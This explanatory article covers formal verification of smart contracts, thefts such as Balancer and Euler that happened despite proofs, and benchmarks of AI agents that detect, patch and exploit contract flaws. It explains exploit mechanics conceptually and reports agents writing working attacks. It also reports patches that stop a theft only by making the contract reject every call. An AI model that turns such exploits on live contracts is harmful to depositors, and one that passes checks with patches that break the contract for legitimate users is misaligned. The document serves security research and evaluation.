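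*Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, 2025) compares Certora's prover for Solidity, Ethereum's main language, with the Move Prover on 66 properties of three small contracts, each written in both languages. Verification was easier in Move, partly because a deposit in Move is the coin itself. A Solidity contract only keeps a record of the deposit, and the developers have to prove that the record matches the coins. But Certora's rules could express more. They could state that a second attempt to complete or cancel the same withdrawal must fail, a property that spans two transactions. They could also catch a contract that changes the receiver's address in the middle of a function, sends the money there and restores the original address before the function ends. The Move Prover did not catch this.

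Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, which check proofs that someone else writes. They can handle almost any property that can be stated mathematically, including sums over unlimited numbers of accounts, which automatic solvers struggle with. The checker is small, which leaves little room for bugs. But many Lean proofs are about a handwritten model of the contract. The explainer *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How* proves properties of a token and a vault this way, and notes that the proofs don't cover the deployed bytecode.

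Baek proves theorems about the contract's bytecode itself. The proofs use a model of Ethereum that passes all 34,205 relevant cases in an official test suite. The user still has to trust that those tests would reveal any difference between the model and the real network.

### Shortcuts that weaken a proof

Fully checking a realistic contract can take a solver too long, so tools check a simplified version. Certora's 2022 paper states that its prover "never makes reasoning errors", unlike a human auditor. But Certora's *Prover Approximations* warns that these simplifications can make the prover miss real bugs. The two statements are compatible only if the first refers to the simplified contract.

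Loops are a common difficulty. If the toy lender accepted many kinds of collateral, it would need a loop to add up their value, and the solver can't follow a loop that may run any number of times. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* explains that the prover replaces such a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, one by default. With two copies, it analyzes customers who have at most two kinds of collateral. If a customer could have more, it normally reports a possible violation, but in "optimistic" mode it ignores those customers and would miss a flaw that needs three kinds. In Certora's example, a function counts up to n and returns n. With two copies in optimistic mode, the prover accepts the false claim that the result is always less than 5.

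Published verification reports state limits on their proofs. Certora's *Formal Verification Report AAVE Token V3* discloses that the verification can't detect violations that need a loop to run more than twice. It marks rules verified only under simplified assumptions with an asterisk, which a reader looking only for check marks could easily overlook.

A proof can cover a loop that runs any number of rounds if someone supplies a loop invariant, a property that each round preserves. *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026) gives the example of a function that computes a power by repeated multiplication. After i rounds, the result is base^i. This is true at the start because base^0 = 1, and each round multiplies the result by the base once more, so the function is correct for every exponent. No method finds such invariants for all loops. Even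 with the right invariant, the solver timed out on the exact condition under which the result becomes too large, and the proof needed extra lemmas.

Calls to other contracts create a different problem. The toy lender's deposit function asks a token contract to move the customer's coins, and the prover often can't know which token contract it will be. It can assume that the other contract might do anything, which is safe but causes false alarms. Or the user can supply particular token contracts, but then the proof holds only for those. For a contract that settles a bet on a price, Bartoletti and colleagues had to give Certora the code of a specific oracle before it could verify that a losing player's claim fails.

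Suppose the developers assume that every token transfer delivers the full amount. Some tokens deduct a fee, so a customer might send 100 coins, of which the lender receives 99 but records 100. The solvency invariant still holds, because it compares only the lender's own records. To catch the shortfall, the developers need another invariant:

C + total debt ≥ total deposits + R

Here C is the number of coins the lender holds and R is its reserve. A deposit of x that arrives in full adds x to both, while a deposit of the fee-charging token adds 99 to C and 100 to R. Trying to prove this invariant with a realistic model of the token would reveal the problem, but if the proof still assumes full delivery, the prover would accept this invariant too.

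Users can also replace a complicated function with a summary, a simpler description of its behavior, such as "returns some number". The result is reliable if they also prove that the summary is accurate. Certora's 2022 paper notes that skipping that proof is sometimes useful, but the summary's accuracy is then another assumption.

An Ethereum transaction pays for each step in units called gas and fails if it runs out. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) reports that Certora and SolCMC, a checker that comes with the Solidity compiler, both leave out gas costs. So a proof from either tool that a withdrawal pays the right amount doesn't establish that the withdrawal can finish. Baek's model includes gas. One theorem gives an exact formula for the gas used by a withdrawal from WETH9, a contract that holds ether and issues a token for it. The formula matched all 3,748 comparable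 withdrawals in a stretch of 30,000 blocks.

Ethereum contracts also store each customer's balance at a location calculated with a hash function, which turns any input into a 256-bit number. Two customers with the same location would share a balance. Some inputs must produce the same number, because there are more possible inputs than 256-bit numbers. A proof that assumes otherwise relies on a false axiom, from which anyone can in principle prove anything. Baek instead assumes only that the accounts in a given history have different locations, which people can check.

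### Why the property is hard to write

Smart contracts are better suited to formal proof than most software. Dill and colleagues note that they are small, run in isolation, do one thing at a time, and always give the same result for the same input. WETH9, which holds about 2.16 million ether, has 3,124 bytes of code. An invariant proof can also ignore failed transactions, since the network undoes them. The toy lender's proof needed four obligations, while a proof about a word processor would have to cover files, networks, screens and threads that interrupt each other.

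The property can still be as hard to get right as the code. Suppose the toy lender takes ether as collateral and lends dollars. If p is the price of ether, the invariant becomes 10·B ≤ 9·p·D. A fall in p can break it without any call to the contract, and a customer who then deposits a little more ether may still be above the limit. That harmless deposit would violate the rule that no call may leave an account owing too much. A better rule is that a call can't push a customer over the limit if the customer was within it beforehand and the price stayed the same. Multiplying two unknowns, p and D, also makes the property much harder for a solver to check.

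A contract can satisfy a correct safety rule and still fail its customers. For example, a lending contract that rejects every call always satisfies the solvency invariant, but its customers can never withdraw their money. Bartoletti and colleagues found that neither Certora nor the Move Prover could express the rule that a customer with a positive balance always has some way to withdraw. Specialized tools can check such rules but are less mature.

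A failed proof can show that the property needs conditions. *When the Proof Refuses, You're Looking at an Attack*, a sequel to the Lean explainer, considers a vault that takes deposits and issues shares. Its author first asked an AI model to prove that a customer who deposits and immediately redeems loses at most a tiny fraction to rounding. The claim was false because, if one share costs more than the whole deposit, the number of shares issued rounds down to zero and the customer loses the deposit. Thieves can cause this by donating money to the vault, which raises the share price.

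Under the revised theorem, the loss is at most ε if the share price is at most P and the deposit is at least (P + 1)/ε, with the price and deposit in the token's smallest units. For a dollar token with a million units to the dollar, a price of 1 and an ε of 0.01%, the minimum deposit is 20,000 units, or two cents. If a donation raises the price to a million units, the minimum is about $10,000. The theorem is correct in both cases, but it helps small depositors only if something else in the vault keeps the price down. Some vaults do this by limiting how fast the price can grow.

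The longer a theorem is, the more a reader has to check. Baek's theorem about WETH9 withdrawals has 27 explicit conditions, and a counterexample refuted a condition in one of Baek's earlier statements. Buterin, whose case for defenders relies heavily on proofs, warns that the statement being proved can be as complicated as the code. He expects proofs to help most where the goal is much simpler than the program, as in some cryptographic software.

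Tools can catch some bad specifications. Certora's prover flags a rule such as "if x = 5, then x > 0", which is true whatever the contract does. Certora also offers a tool that makes small changes to the contract, such as deleting a check. If the altered contract still passes, the rules may be too weak. For example, removing the check from the repaired donate function should make the solvency proof fail. These tests can't reveal that the developers forgot a property if none of the changes violates it.

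Grieskamp and colleagues automate part of the work by deriving specifications from the code and letting an AI agent fill the gaps. This is useful for the many supporting functions whose specifications only restate what they do. But a specification derived from the faulty donate function would accurately describe how it lets customers become insolvent, and someone would still have to decide that this is wrong.

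### When does a proof pay?

Writing specifications is much of the work in a formal proof. Diem's developers wrote about 6,500 lines of specification for 8,800 lines of code, counting comments in both. *PropertyGPT* (2024) describes Certora's language as difficult for contract developers because some rules require details of how a contract stores its data. According to the Lean explainer, older, handwritten proofs for sizable projects took several person-years.

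Few prices for formal verification are public. An early Certora slide deck claimed that customers would pay six figures or more. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* reports that Euler spent roughly $4 million on the security of its second version, including audits, testing and a contest. As part of this work, two Certora engineers joined the team for six months and helped prove that a customer's financial health can't change unless their balances or the prices of their assets do. The $4 million is about 2% of what a thief took from the first version. With similar deposits, the work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such theft by more than two percentage points.

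The same reasoning gives a rough test for any project. A proof is worth buying if it costs less than V × p × s, where V is the money a thief could take, p is the chance that a thief exploits a code flaw, and s is the share of those flaws that the proof would rule out. With $50 million at risk, a 3% chance of theft and a proof that rules out half the flaws, the expected saving is $750,000. With $5 million at risk, it is $75,000, which is less than a six-figure proof would cost.

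Certora, which sells formal verification, points out that developers can rerun a specification automatically whenever their code changes. *Formal Verification 101 for Blockchain Systems and Smart Contracts* (2020), from another seller, Runtime Verification, argues that tests can never cover an unlimited number of cases. It also claims that "we can prove that our source code has no bugs", which is true only if "bug" means a violation of the written requirements.

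Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* is more cautious, although Nethermind sells proofs too. It says proofs aren't economical for most software and recommends audits and continuous testing as the baseline for most applications. According to the paper, proofs are most worthwhile for small components that many other systems depend on, and increasingly worthwhile for the critical invariants of contracts that hold a lot of money. It also reports that writing a specification can be valuable before anyone attempts a proof. At one DeFi pool, doing so revealed a rounding error and a safety lock that could shut out a legitimate participant.

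Nethermind also makes an economic argument, estimating that code flaws caused $500 million to $700 million of losses in 2025 and that the industry spends less than $100 million a year on formal verification. The loss estimate looks high, since Immunefi's total for all DeFi thefts that year, including those with stolen keys, was $680 million. Even with accurate figures, the comparison would not show that more spending is worthwhile, because that depends on how many of the losses additional proofs would prevent.

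Some sceptics doubt that even correct proofs make systems safer. Buterin cites the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who criticized an encryption method that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt a message without the key could also solve a hard mathematical problem, and so work out the key. But the same link let attackers work out the key if they could trick its owner into decrypting messages of their choice. Koblitz and Menezes gave further examples of designs that became easier to prove secure but also easier to break in ways the proof didn't consider. Similarly, contract developers might simplify a price calculation to suit the solver and make the price easier to manipulate.

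## Have contracts with formal proofs been exploited?

Yes, thieves robbed Balancer and Euler after a verification firm had proved properties of their contracts. But in the best-documented cases, no thief broke a property that anyone had proved for the code in use. That standard is easy to meet, because a theft can contradict a proof only if the prover has a bug or its model of the blockchain is wrong. It matters more to depositors whether the proved properties cover the ways a thief can take their money.

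The gaps fall into several types, and in two cases people found the problem before anyone lost money:

| Gap | Case | What someone had proved | What went wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing property | Balancer v2, 2025 | Rules about the number of pool shares | A rounding error lowered the value of each share | About $121M |
| Code changed after the proof | Euler v1, 2023 | Properties of the 2021 code | A 2022 upgrade added the gift function | $197M |
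| Faulty compiler | Curve pools, 2023 | No known proof | The compiler split a shared lock | $52M to $70M |
| Software outside the proof | Bybit, 2025 | Properties of some versions of the wallet contract | A tampered web page collected valid signatures | $1.4B |
| Software outside the proof | KelpDAO, 2026 | Properties of a LayerZero contract | A verifier signed a false message | $292M |
| Wrong assumption about the environment | Ethereum deposit contract, 2020 | Correct handling of deposits at current fees | A future fee increase could have blocked all deposits | None |
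| Functions checked one at a time | MakerDAO, 2022 | The behavior of single functions | Two calls together broke an accounting equation | None |

### Balancer: the missing property

The attacker who stole from Balancer in November 2025 targeted a type of pool that Certora had verified three years earlier. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) describes work done from June through September 2022 and lists ComposableStablePool, the contract behind most of the robbed pools, among the contracts covered.

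Balancer's customers deposit assets in a pool and receive shares in it. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the firm had proved that customers' share balances never add up to more than the total number of shares, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. The thief attacked the value of the shares, which neither property covers.

Balancer lets a customer owe shares for the length of one batch of trades. The thief used this to nearly empty each pool, because the rounding error matters only at tiny balances. The following example uses invented numbers:

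| Step | Pool's assets | Shares the pool counts as sold | Value of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | 100 | $1.00 |
| Thief trades 90 borrowed shares for $90 | $10 | 10 | $1.00 |
| Thief gains $8 from repeated rounding errors | $2 | 10 | $0.20 |
| Thief buys back 90 shares for $18 and settles the debt | $20 | 100 | $0.20 |

The thief leaves with $80, and customers who owned $100 of assets now own $20. The total number of shares never changes, so both proved properties hold throughout.

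After the theft, Certora named two rules that would have exposed the flaw. The first, which the third step breaks, is that no customer's action may lower the value of a share. The second is that trading one token for another and back must never yield a profit. In *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), Trail of Bits considers the usual rule of thumb, that rounding must favor the protocol, too weak for attacks that combine several operations.

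Certora might have missed the error even if it had written the right rule. To make the 2022 proofs manageable, it had replaced the pools' pricing formulas with simpler descriptions, and it now warns that this can hide small rounding errors that add up. The error the thief used came earlier, in the step that converts the amounts, so a prover might still have caught it. Certora proved a round-trip rule for Balancer's third version, but only on a simplified pool. Where the calculations were too complex to prove, it relied on tests.

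Auditors had come close to the flaw several times. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of OpenZeppelin trace it to the function that converts amounts, which the firm reviewed in early 2021. According to a comment in the code, the rounding was harmless unless a pool changed how it calculated the conversion rate. Between July and September 2021, Balancer's developers added three types of pool that changed this calculation. OpenZeppelin's second review covered only older pools and ended ten days before the developers added the last of the new types, which later became ComposableStablePool.

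In October 2021, Trail of Bits reported the same rounding problem in another of the new pool types, but couldn't tell whether a thief could exploit it there and gave it "undetermined severity". The firm reviewed ComposableStablePool in September 2022, but the scope explicitly excluded the mathematical library. Four firms had each reviewed a different part of Balancer's second version. OpenZeppelin concludes that developers should keep at least one auditor permanently. It sells that service, but its account of the dates supports the argument.

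The threat also changed after Balancer's 2022 proofs. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the industry didn't consider rounding errors a major risk. In 2023 a thief used one to drain the lender Hundred Finance, and others used the same flaw against several protocols, including Sonne Finance in 2024. Balancer's code hadn't changed and the proofs were still valid, but the list of properties they covered was out of date. Anyone could have added a rule about share value and run the prover again in the two years before the Balancer theft. Trail of Bits recommends updating a project's tests after every new kind of attack, and the same advice applies to specifications.

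A warning in that period would have helped some depositors more than others. Balancer could pause its newest composable pools, and did so during the attack. But the developers' power to pause the previous generation had expired, according to *Balancer*, an article on the crypto-theft site Rekt, so depositors in those pools would have had to withdraw their money themselves.

The flaw also affected other exchanges, because 27 projects had copied Balancer's code. The thief had published a helper contract that did the difficult arithmetic, and the first imitator attacked 53 minutes after the original theft. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* puts the initial losses at about $113 million for Balancer, $12.4 million for a copy called BEX and $3.8 million for Beets. Buterin counts the growing stock of well-reviewed code among the defenders' advantages. Copying code lets many projects benefit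 from one proof, but it also gives them the same gaps, and some of these projects had no way to respond quickly. BEX recovered its money only because the operators of its blockchain, Berachain, halted the whole network and reversed the theft.

AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that Balancer's final account put the theft at $121.1 million, with $45.7 million recovered or protected, and concludes that the attackers still control $75.4 million. But $19.3 million of the protected money was in pools that Balancer paused in time, so it was probably never stolen. If the $121.1 million counts only stolen money, the attackers kept about $95 million.

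### Euler: code added after the proof

Certora's verification of Euler came too early to cover the faulty function. DeFiSafety (2023), which rates protocols, dates the work to October 31, 2021, six weeks before Euler launched. Certora found three high-severity flaws, and Euler fixed them all. Euler added the faulty function, which let customers give deposits to the reserve, in a July 2022 upgrade called eIP-14, according to CertiK.

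Sherlock reviewed the new function in Euler's upgrade and accepted responsibility for missing the flaw, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*. Omniscia, one of Euler's auditors, said the function was outside the scope of its own audits, CryptoPotato reports. Euler also had a $1 million bug bounty, and its tests exercised 98% of its code.

DeFiSafety's rating form includes a question about whether a protocol "has undergone Formal Verification", and for Euler the answer was yes. Euler had been verified at some point, but that didn't necessarily cover the code that held customers' money. It would be more useful to ask whether the proof covers the version now in use and which properties it establishes.

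If Certora's 2021 specification contained a rule that no call may leave a customer insolvent, rerunning the specification on the upgrade would have produced a counterexample, like the one for the toy lender's donate function. If it had no such rule, Euler lacked both the right property and a current proof. In either case, checking this one-sentence rule against the upgrade would have exposed an attack that took several steps and two accounts. Certora's *The Holy Grail* argues that such specifications can be easier to understand than the exploits they prevent, and the solvency rule is a good example.

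The exact wording of a rule still matters. For its second version, Euler Finance mainly aimed to prove a different rule, that a customer's financial health can't change unless their balances or the prices of their assets do. As Euler words it, this rule alone wouldn't exclude the faulty gift function, because a gift changes the customer's balance. The formal version may be stricter, and Euler may have proved solvency separately, but someone who read only the summary could easily think the rule covers the 2023 attack.

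### Curve: a compiler that broke the locks

The thieves who robbed Curve's pools on July 30, 2023, exploited a bug in the Vyper compiler that kept functions from sharing a lock. A lock is a flag in the contract's storage, and all functions that use the same lock name must check the same flag.

Vyper's developers describe in their post-mortem how they lost that guarantee. In 2021 they withdrew two releases of the compiler after changes to how it assigned storage, including one release that could put a lock in the same place as other data. The repair, released that July, moved the code that assigned storage to locks and accidentally dropped a check for whether a lock name already had a place. As a result, functions sharing a lock name each got a separate flag. The compiler could also print a map of a contract's storage, but the map listed only one flag for each name, so a developer who inspected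 it saw only unexplained gaps.

Someone noticed the gaps a few months later but took them for wasted space, "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". Two changes then removed the flaw, and the developers added the test that would have caught it. The corrected compiler came out on November 30, 2021. But nobody realized that contracts already in use were in danger or warned the teams that had deployed them. Thieves exploited the flaw 20 months after the fix.

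In *Vyper hack timeline*, Chen, an auditor who took part in the rescue effort, rejects the conclusion that formal verification is the answer. Chen argues that an ordinary test could have caught the bug and doubts that proofs are as useful for a fairly simple compiler. The record partly supports this. A user discovered the lock problem in one of the withdrawn releases because the tests for Yearn's contracts failed. The Vyper project's tests at the time never tried to enter one locked function from another, so they couldn't detect the later mistake.

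Chen mentions no formal proof of the robbed pools, so the thefts probably don't count as a failure of one. The source code was correct, so only a proof about the compiled code could have exposed the separate flags, and only if someone had specified that no locked function may start while another is running.

CertiK's *Vyper Incident Analysis* gives the losses as $52 million, while Anderson's *Curve Finance and the Vyper Vulnerability* (2023) gives about $70 million. Part of the difference may come from money that people later returned, including money that an automated trader took from one pool minutes before Chen's group could rescue it.

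### Bybit and KelpDAO: proofs about the wrong part

The contracts involved in two much larger thefts had also undergone formal verification. By 2020, verifiers had used the K framework on the multi-signature wallet Gnosis Safe, later renamed Safe. Certora lists a verification of a later version. Bybit's Safe wallet may have run a version that neither project covered, but a proof would not have prevented the theft, because no property of the contract could require that its owners saw the true instruction on their screens.

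In August and September 2023, Certora also verified the second version of LayerZero's Endpoint, the contract through which applications exchange messages between blockchains, and found flaws of up to critical severity. If KelpDAO's bridge used this version, it relied on one of the more carefully checked contracts in the industry. The theft still succeeded because the signature the contract checked was genuine.

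Bybit and KelpDAO together lost about $1.7 billion, more than four times the combined losses of Balancer, Euler and Curve's pools. More proofs about contract code would not have prevented those two losses.

Runtime Verification suggests applying formal methods to the whole arrangement instead. Before launch, a team would build a mathematical model of its bridge, including the verifiers, and calculate how much money each failure would put at risk. The team could then compare the cost of adding verifiers with the cost of a circuit breaker on the bridge or on the lenders that accept its tokens as collateral. The company, which sells this kind of work, acknowledges that a model doesn't guarantee safety. The danger of relying on one verifier was known before the KelpDAO theft, so a model could have helped mainly by estimating the possible loss.

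### The deposit contract and other successes

Ethereum's deposit contract is the best-known success. To help run the network as validators, people must send ether to the contract, which keeps a compact summary of all deposits so the rest of the network can check them. The original version had about 100 lines of Vyper code. Verifiers spent seven working weeks on it, two on the algorithm and five on the roughly 3,000 compiled instructions, which they checked because they didn't want to trust the compiler.

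They found four problems before the launch:

- When every place in the summary was full, the contract reported the summary of an empty list. The verifiers had read the code and thought it correct, and discovered the mistake only when their proof failed. It could never have mattered in practice, because filling the list would take over four billion deposits of at least one ether, and fewer than 130 million ether existed.
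- A Vyper bug made one function return data in the wrong format, which could have misled other contracts.
- The contract accepted some badly formatted deposits. A customer whose software made such a mistake would have lost the money for good, so the developers added a checksum that rejects these deposits.
- Another Vyper bug fixed the amount of gas for certain internal calls. If the network later raised the price of those calls, the contract would have rejected every deposit.

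The last problem shows how an assumption can undermine a proof. The verifiers had considered only the then-current fees, and nobody had told them that the contract must also survive future fee changes. They learned this late in the project, when they read the formal specification with the contract's developers. Bug fixes also changed the code repeatedly, and re-proving new versions took about a fifth of the work on the compiled instructions.

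According to *Deposit Contract*, the notes published with the code of Ethereum's final contract, a developer rewrote the contract in Solidity, verifiers had checked the new version by June 2020, and it then replaced the Vyper version. Consensys, an Ethereum software company that published its own proof of the algorithm, reports that the contract launched in November 2020 and by 2021 had taken in almost 7.16 million ether, then worth $25 billion.

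That sum makes the test look more severe than it is. The contract accepts money but has no function for paying it out, so a thief can't trick it into releasing the deposits. A thief would have to make the contract record a deposit that nobody had made, then claim the credit elsewhere. The four problems are better evidence for the value of proofs than the years without a theft. They were real mistakes, at least one of which a careful reading had missed, and the verifiers found them with a few weeks' work.

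The prover also exposed the flaw in MakerDAO's accounting equation before anyone lost money. Certora reports that it and three other firms found flaws in the fourth version of the exchange Uniswap before launch, including a way to count the same payment twice on the Celo blockchain. But most of these projects combine proofs with manual code review, which makes it hard to know which to credit. For example, two Certora researchers reviewed Balancer's pools by hand in 2022 while the prover ran.

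Contracts still need review after a formal proof, as Balancer's third version shows. Certora worked on the code in August and September 2024, and its *Balancer V3* reports that the code obeyed every formal rule the firm had written. That December, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) listed three flaws that allowed anyone to drain the exchange's main vault. Balancer's developers were changing the code throughout Certora's work, so some or all of these flaws may have been new. It is also unclear whether any of Certora's rules covered the functions involved.

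### Do the proofs deserve the credit?

Certora has published reports on the lenders Aave and Euler, the exchange Uniswap, and Lido, which pools customers' ether for validators. Certora's *Formal Verification of Aave's protocol-V2* (2020) covered the lending pool and the tokens that represent deposits and debts. Another lender, Morpho, publishes its own list of verified code. These publications show how widely developers use proofs, but not whether the verified contracts later lost money. Aave's bad debt from the KelpDAO theft also shows that correct code isn't enough to prevent losses.

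Even a perfect record among these protocols wouldn't prove that verification protected them. Teams that can afford proofs can also afford experienced developers, several audits and large bounties. Euler's $4 million security budget for its second version covered audits and a contest as well as proofs. A simpler design may help too. Balancer replaced composable pools in its third version and used the same precision for every token, so those changes could explain fewer rounding errors there. But selection can also make proofs look worse than they are, as it probably did for audits in Landsman and colleagues' study.

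A fair comparison would have to track versions of code instead of protocols. For each month, researchers would record whether a proof covered the deployed version, which properties it established and how much money the contract held. They would also separate thefts through contract code from thefts through stolen keys. Euler would then count as verified until July 2022 and only partly verified afterward, whereas a comparison by protocol would wrongly imply that a current proof had failed to prevent the theft. Even this method couldn't remove unmeasured differences between the teams.

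A lottery could test whether proofs prevent thefts. A foundation might offer free verification, let protocols apply, and choose the winners at random. All applicants would be equally eager for a proof, so a later difference in thefts between winners and losers would come either from the proofs or from chance. But thefts are rare. About 4% of the protocols in Landsman and colleagues' data were hacked within six months of launch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, the lottery would need about 1,100 protocols in each group. At $100,000 each, the winners' proofs would cost $110 million, which is more than Nethermind's estimate of what the whole industry spends on formal verification in a year. Assuming that proofs would halve the number of hacks is also generous, because some hacks would involve stolen keys, and proofs could not halve those.

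An experiment that counted flaws would be much cheaper than one that waited for thefts. Researchers could randomly assign projects to a proof or to an ordinary audit of the same price, let the developers fix what turned up, and then hold an identical contest on every project. In the contests that Zhang and colleagues studied, reviewers found about three serious flaws per project. If the number of flaws varied between projects only by chance, about 40 projects in each group would be enough to detect a fall from three to two. The experiment would need more than that because some projects are far buggier than others. It would also miss any advantage proofs have against flaws that contest reviewers are unlikely to find, such as Balancer's rounding error.

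## Has AI bug-finding helped attackers or defenders of smart contracts more?

AI bug-finding has probably helped attackers more with running contracts and defenders more with code that hasn't launched. For a few dollars, an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) can search a contract for flaws and often write a working attack on it. A thief can use the results immediately, but the owner may be unable to repair a running contract. Before launch, the owner can run the same agent first and fix what it finds.

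The thefts are weaker evidence. Several security experts believe thieves already use AI on a large scale, but they infer this from the pattern of attacks. Losses from code flaws stayed roughly level through the first half of 2026, while AI models improved quickly.

### Testing agents on past thefts

Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Smart contracts suit benchmarks well because anyone can copy a blockchain's state from a past moment and run an attack on the copy. This shows how much the attack would have earned, and no real money moves.

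Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025, in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a training program for researchers. It contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025, excluding thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception. For each contract, an AI agent gets the source code, a copy of the blockchain, a million units of the blockchain's currency and one hour. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 units more than it started with. Ten models each had eight tries per contract. Together they produced working attacks on 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

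In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues) updated the test with 12 thefts reported after January 1 of that year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in the test, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a broader benchmark, which OpenAI released in February with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, mostly Code4rena contests, and sets three tasks:

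- To detect, the agent reviews a project's code and earns credit for each known flaw in its report.
- To patch, it changes the code so that the attack fails and everything else still works.
- To exploit, it has to drain the contract's money on a private test blockchain.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which is about six months older. The best scores at launch on the other tasks were 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for patching, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

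A month later, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reran the detection and exploitation tasks with more models and different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. The best detection score was almost unchanged at 47.5%, but the rankings changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on exploitation with 61.1%, while GPT-5.3-Codex reached at most 49.7%. Changing only the scaffold moved detection scores by up to five percentage points, so small gaps between models on these benchmarks mean little.

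*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three tasks to 541 real thefts on nine blockchains. Its detection task is stricter, because the agent must name the faulty function and identify which of five types of flaw it contains. For exploitation, the agent's score is its profit as a share of the real thief's. A patch counts only if it stops a replay of the theft and still lets honest customers' past transactions go through. The strongest setup overall used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

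| Test | Cases | Best at detecting | Best at exploiting | Best at patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 405 past thefts | – | 51% (ten models together) | – |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 117 audit findings | 46% | 71% | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues' new cases, March 2026 | 22 thefts | 65% | 0% | – |
| SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | 12 thefts | – | 100% | – |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 541 thefts (200 for exploiting, 94 for patching) | 38% | 44% | 23% |

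The exploitation scores range from 0% to 100%, partly because the models have memorized old cases and partly because the tests differ in how much help they give the agent.

### Finding a flaw or remembering it

Large thefts and contest findings attract detailed write-ups, often with working attack code. If these were published before a language model's training cutoff, its training data may include the answers to a benchmark built from them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 flaws, and a model has memorized 30 of them and can find 20% of the rest. It will score 44%, more than twice the 20% it would find in new code.

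OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that models may have already seen many of EVMbench's cases in training. Most of the cases come from public contests in 2024 and 2025, while the training text of Claude Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned. OpenZeppelin also examined some of the newer cases and concluded that four "high severity" flaws weren't exploitable. One of them required a subtraction to wrap around below zero, which the contract's compiler version prevents. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is building its own AI tools, but anyone can check this point against the code.

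CyberChainBench suggests how much memory of past thefts might help a model. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 36.3% of the flaws behind thefts before 2025 and 20.9% of the later ones. Its exploitation score fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%, perhaps because remembering the name of a flaw helps less when the task is to write an attack. Huang and colleagues state that all 86 later cases postdate every model's cutoff, but this conflicts with the dates OpenZeppelin gives for two of the models. The effect of memory could therefore be larger than the measured gap, or smaller if recent flaws are harder to recognize.

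Memorization doesn't explain the success rate on SCONE-bench. Three models together reproduced 19 of the 34 thefts that came after their training cutoffs, or 56%, about the same rate as on the full set. A year earlier, the best models had managed 2%. But the simulated takings from the later thefts were only $4.6 million, much less than on the full set, and two thefts accounted for 92% of that amount. The total is less than 1% of the DeFi losses that Immunefi recorded for 2025, so agents that could repeat half of the thefts could take only a small part of the money.

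Peng and colleagues collected 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested was already finished, so the models could not have memorized them. They gave five agents up to six hours on each theft, and none of the 110 pairings produced a profitable attack. This seems to contradict SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded on 13 of 20 recent thefts.

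The setups differ in ways that probably matter. An agent in SCONE-bench starts with a large sum of money, so it never needs a flash loan, and it gets eight tries. In Peng and colleagues' test, agents had to raise the money themselves and often failed to chain together the loans, permissions and trades that an attack required. The samples are also small and differ from each other. Mythos Preview's perfect score two months later makes it unsafe to treat the zero as a lasting limit, and models released since then are probably stronger.

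### Which task is hardest?

EVMbench concludes that finding the flaw is the main obstacle. Human hints raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%, and GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of the flaws once it was told which mechanism was broken. Peng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a study of 22 thefts, in which the best agent detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded but no agent exploited any.

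Patching was the hardest task on CyberChainBench, even though the agent got the most help with it. The benchmark gives the agent the type of flaw, the faulty function and the transactions of the original theft. GPT-5.5 still produced a working repair in only 23.4% of cases. Its patches stopped the theft in 47.9% of cases, but half of those broke something for legitimate users. A patch can stop a theft by making the contract reject every call. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the thefts but kept the contract usable in only 1.1% of cases.

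Scores on exploiting and detecting flaws aren't directly comparable, because CyberChainBench gives the attacking agent the name of the faulty function. But attackers also have an advantage outside the laboratory, because an attacking agent can try something, check whether its balance went up, and try again. An agent reviewing code gets no signal that it has found the last flaw, and OpenAI reports that some agents stopped after the first one.

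Even so, defenders now have a much better tool than before. The five automatic tools in Chaliasos and colleagues' earlier study found the flaw in 11 of 127 attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 13 of 20. The samples differ, and Peng and colleagues chose thefts with a single flaw in the code. They also didn't count false alarms, so a developer might have had to find the real warning among many false ones. But all or nearly all of the agents detected the flaw in six of the 22 thefts, and a scan costing a few dollars would probably have warned those six teams before launch.

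### What a scan is worth

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) asked who can afford to look for flaws when both sides have the same tools. Their agent, A1, reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts. It succeeded on 17 of the 27 thefts in a standard set, while a specialized fuzzer succeeded on 10. Attempts with the strongest model cost $3.59 on average.

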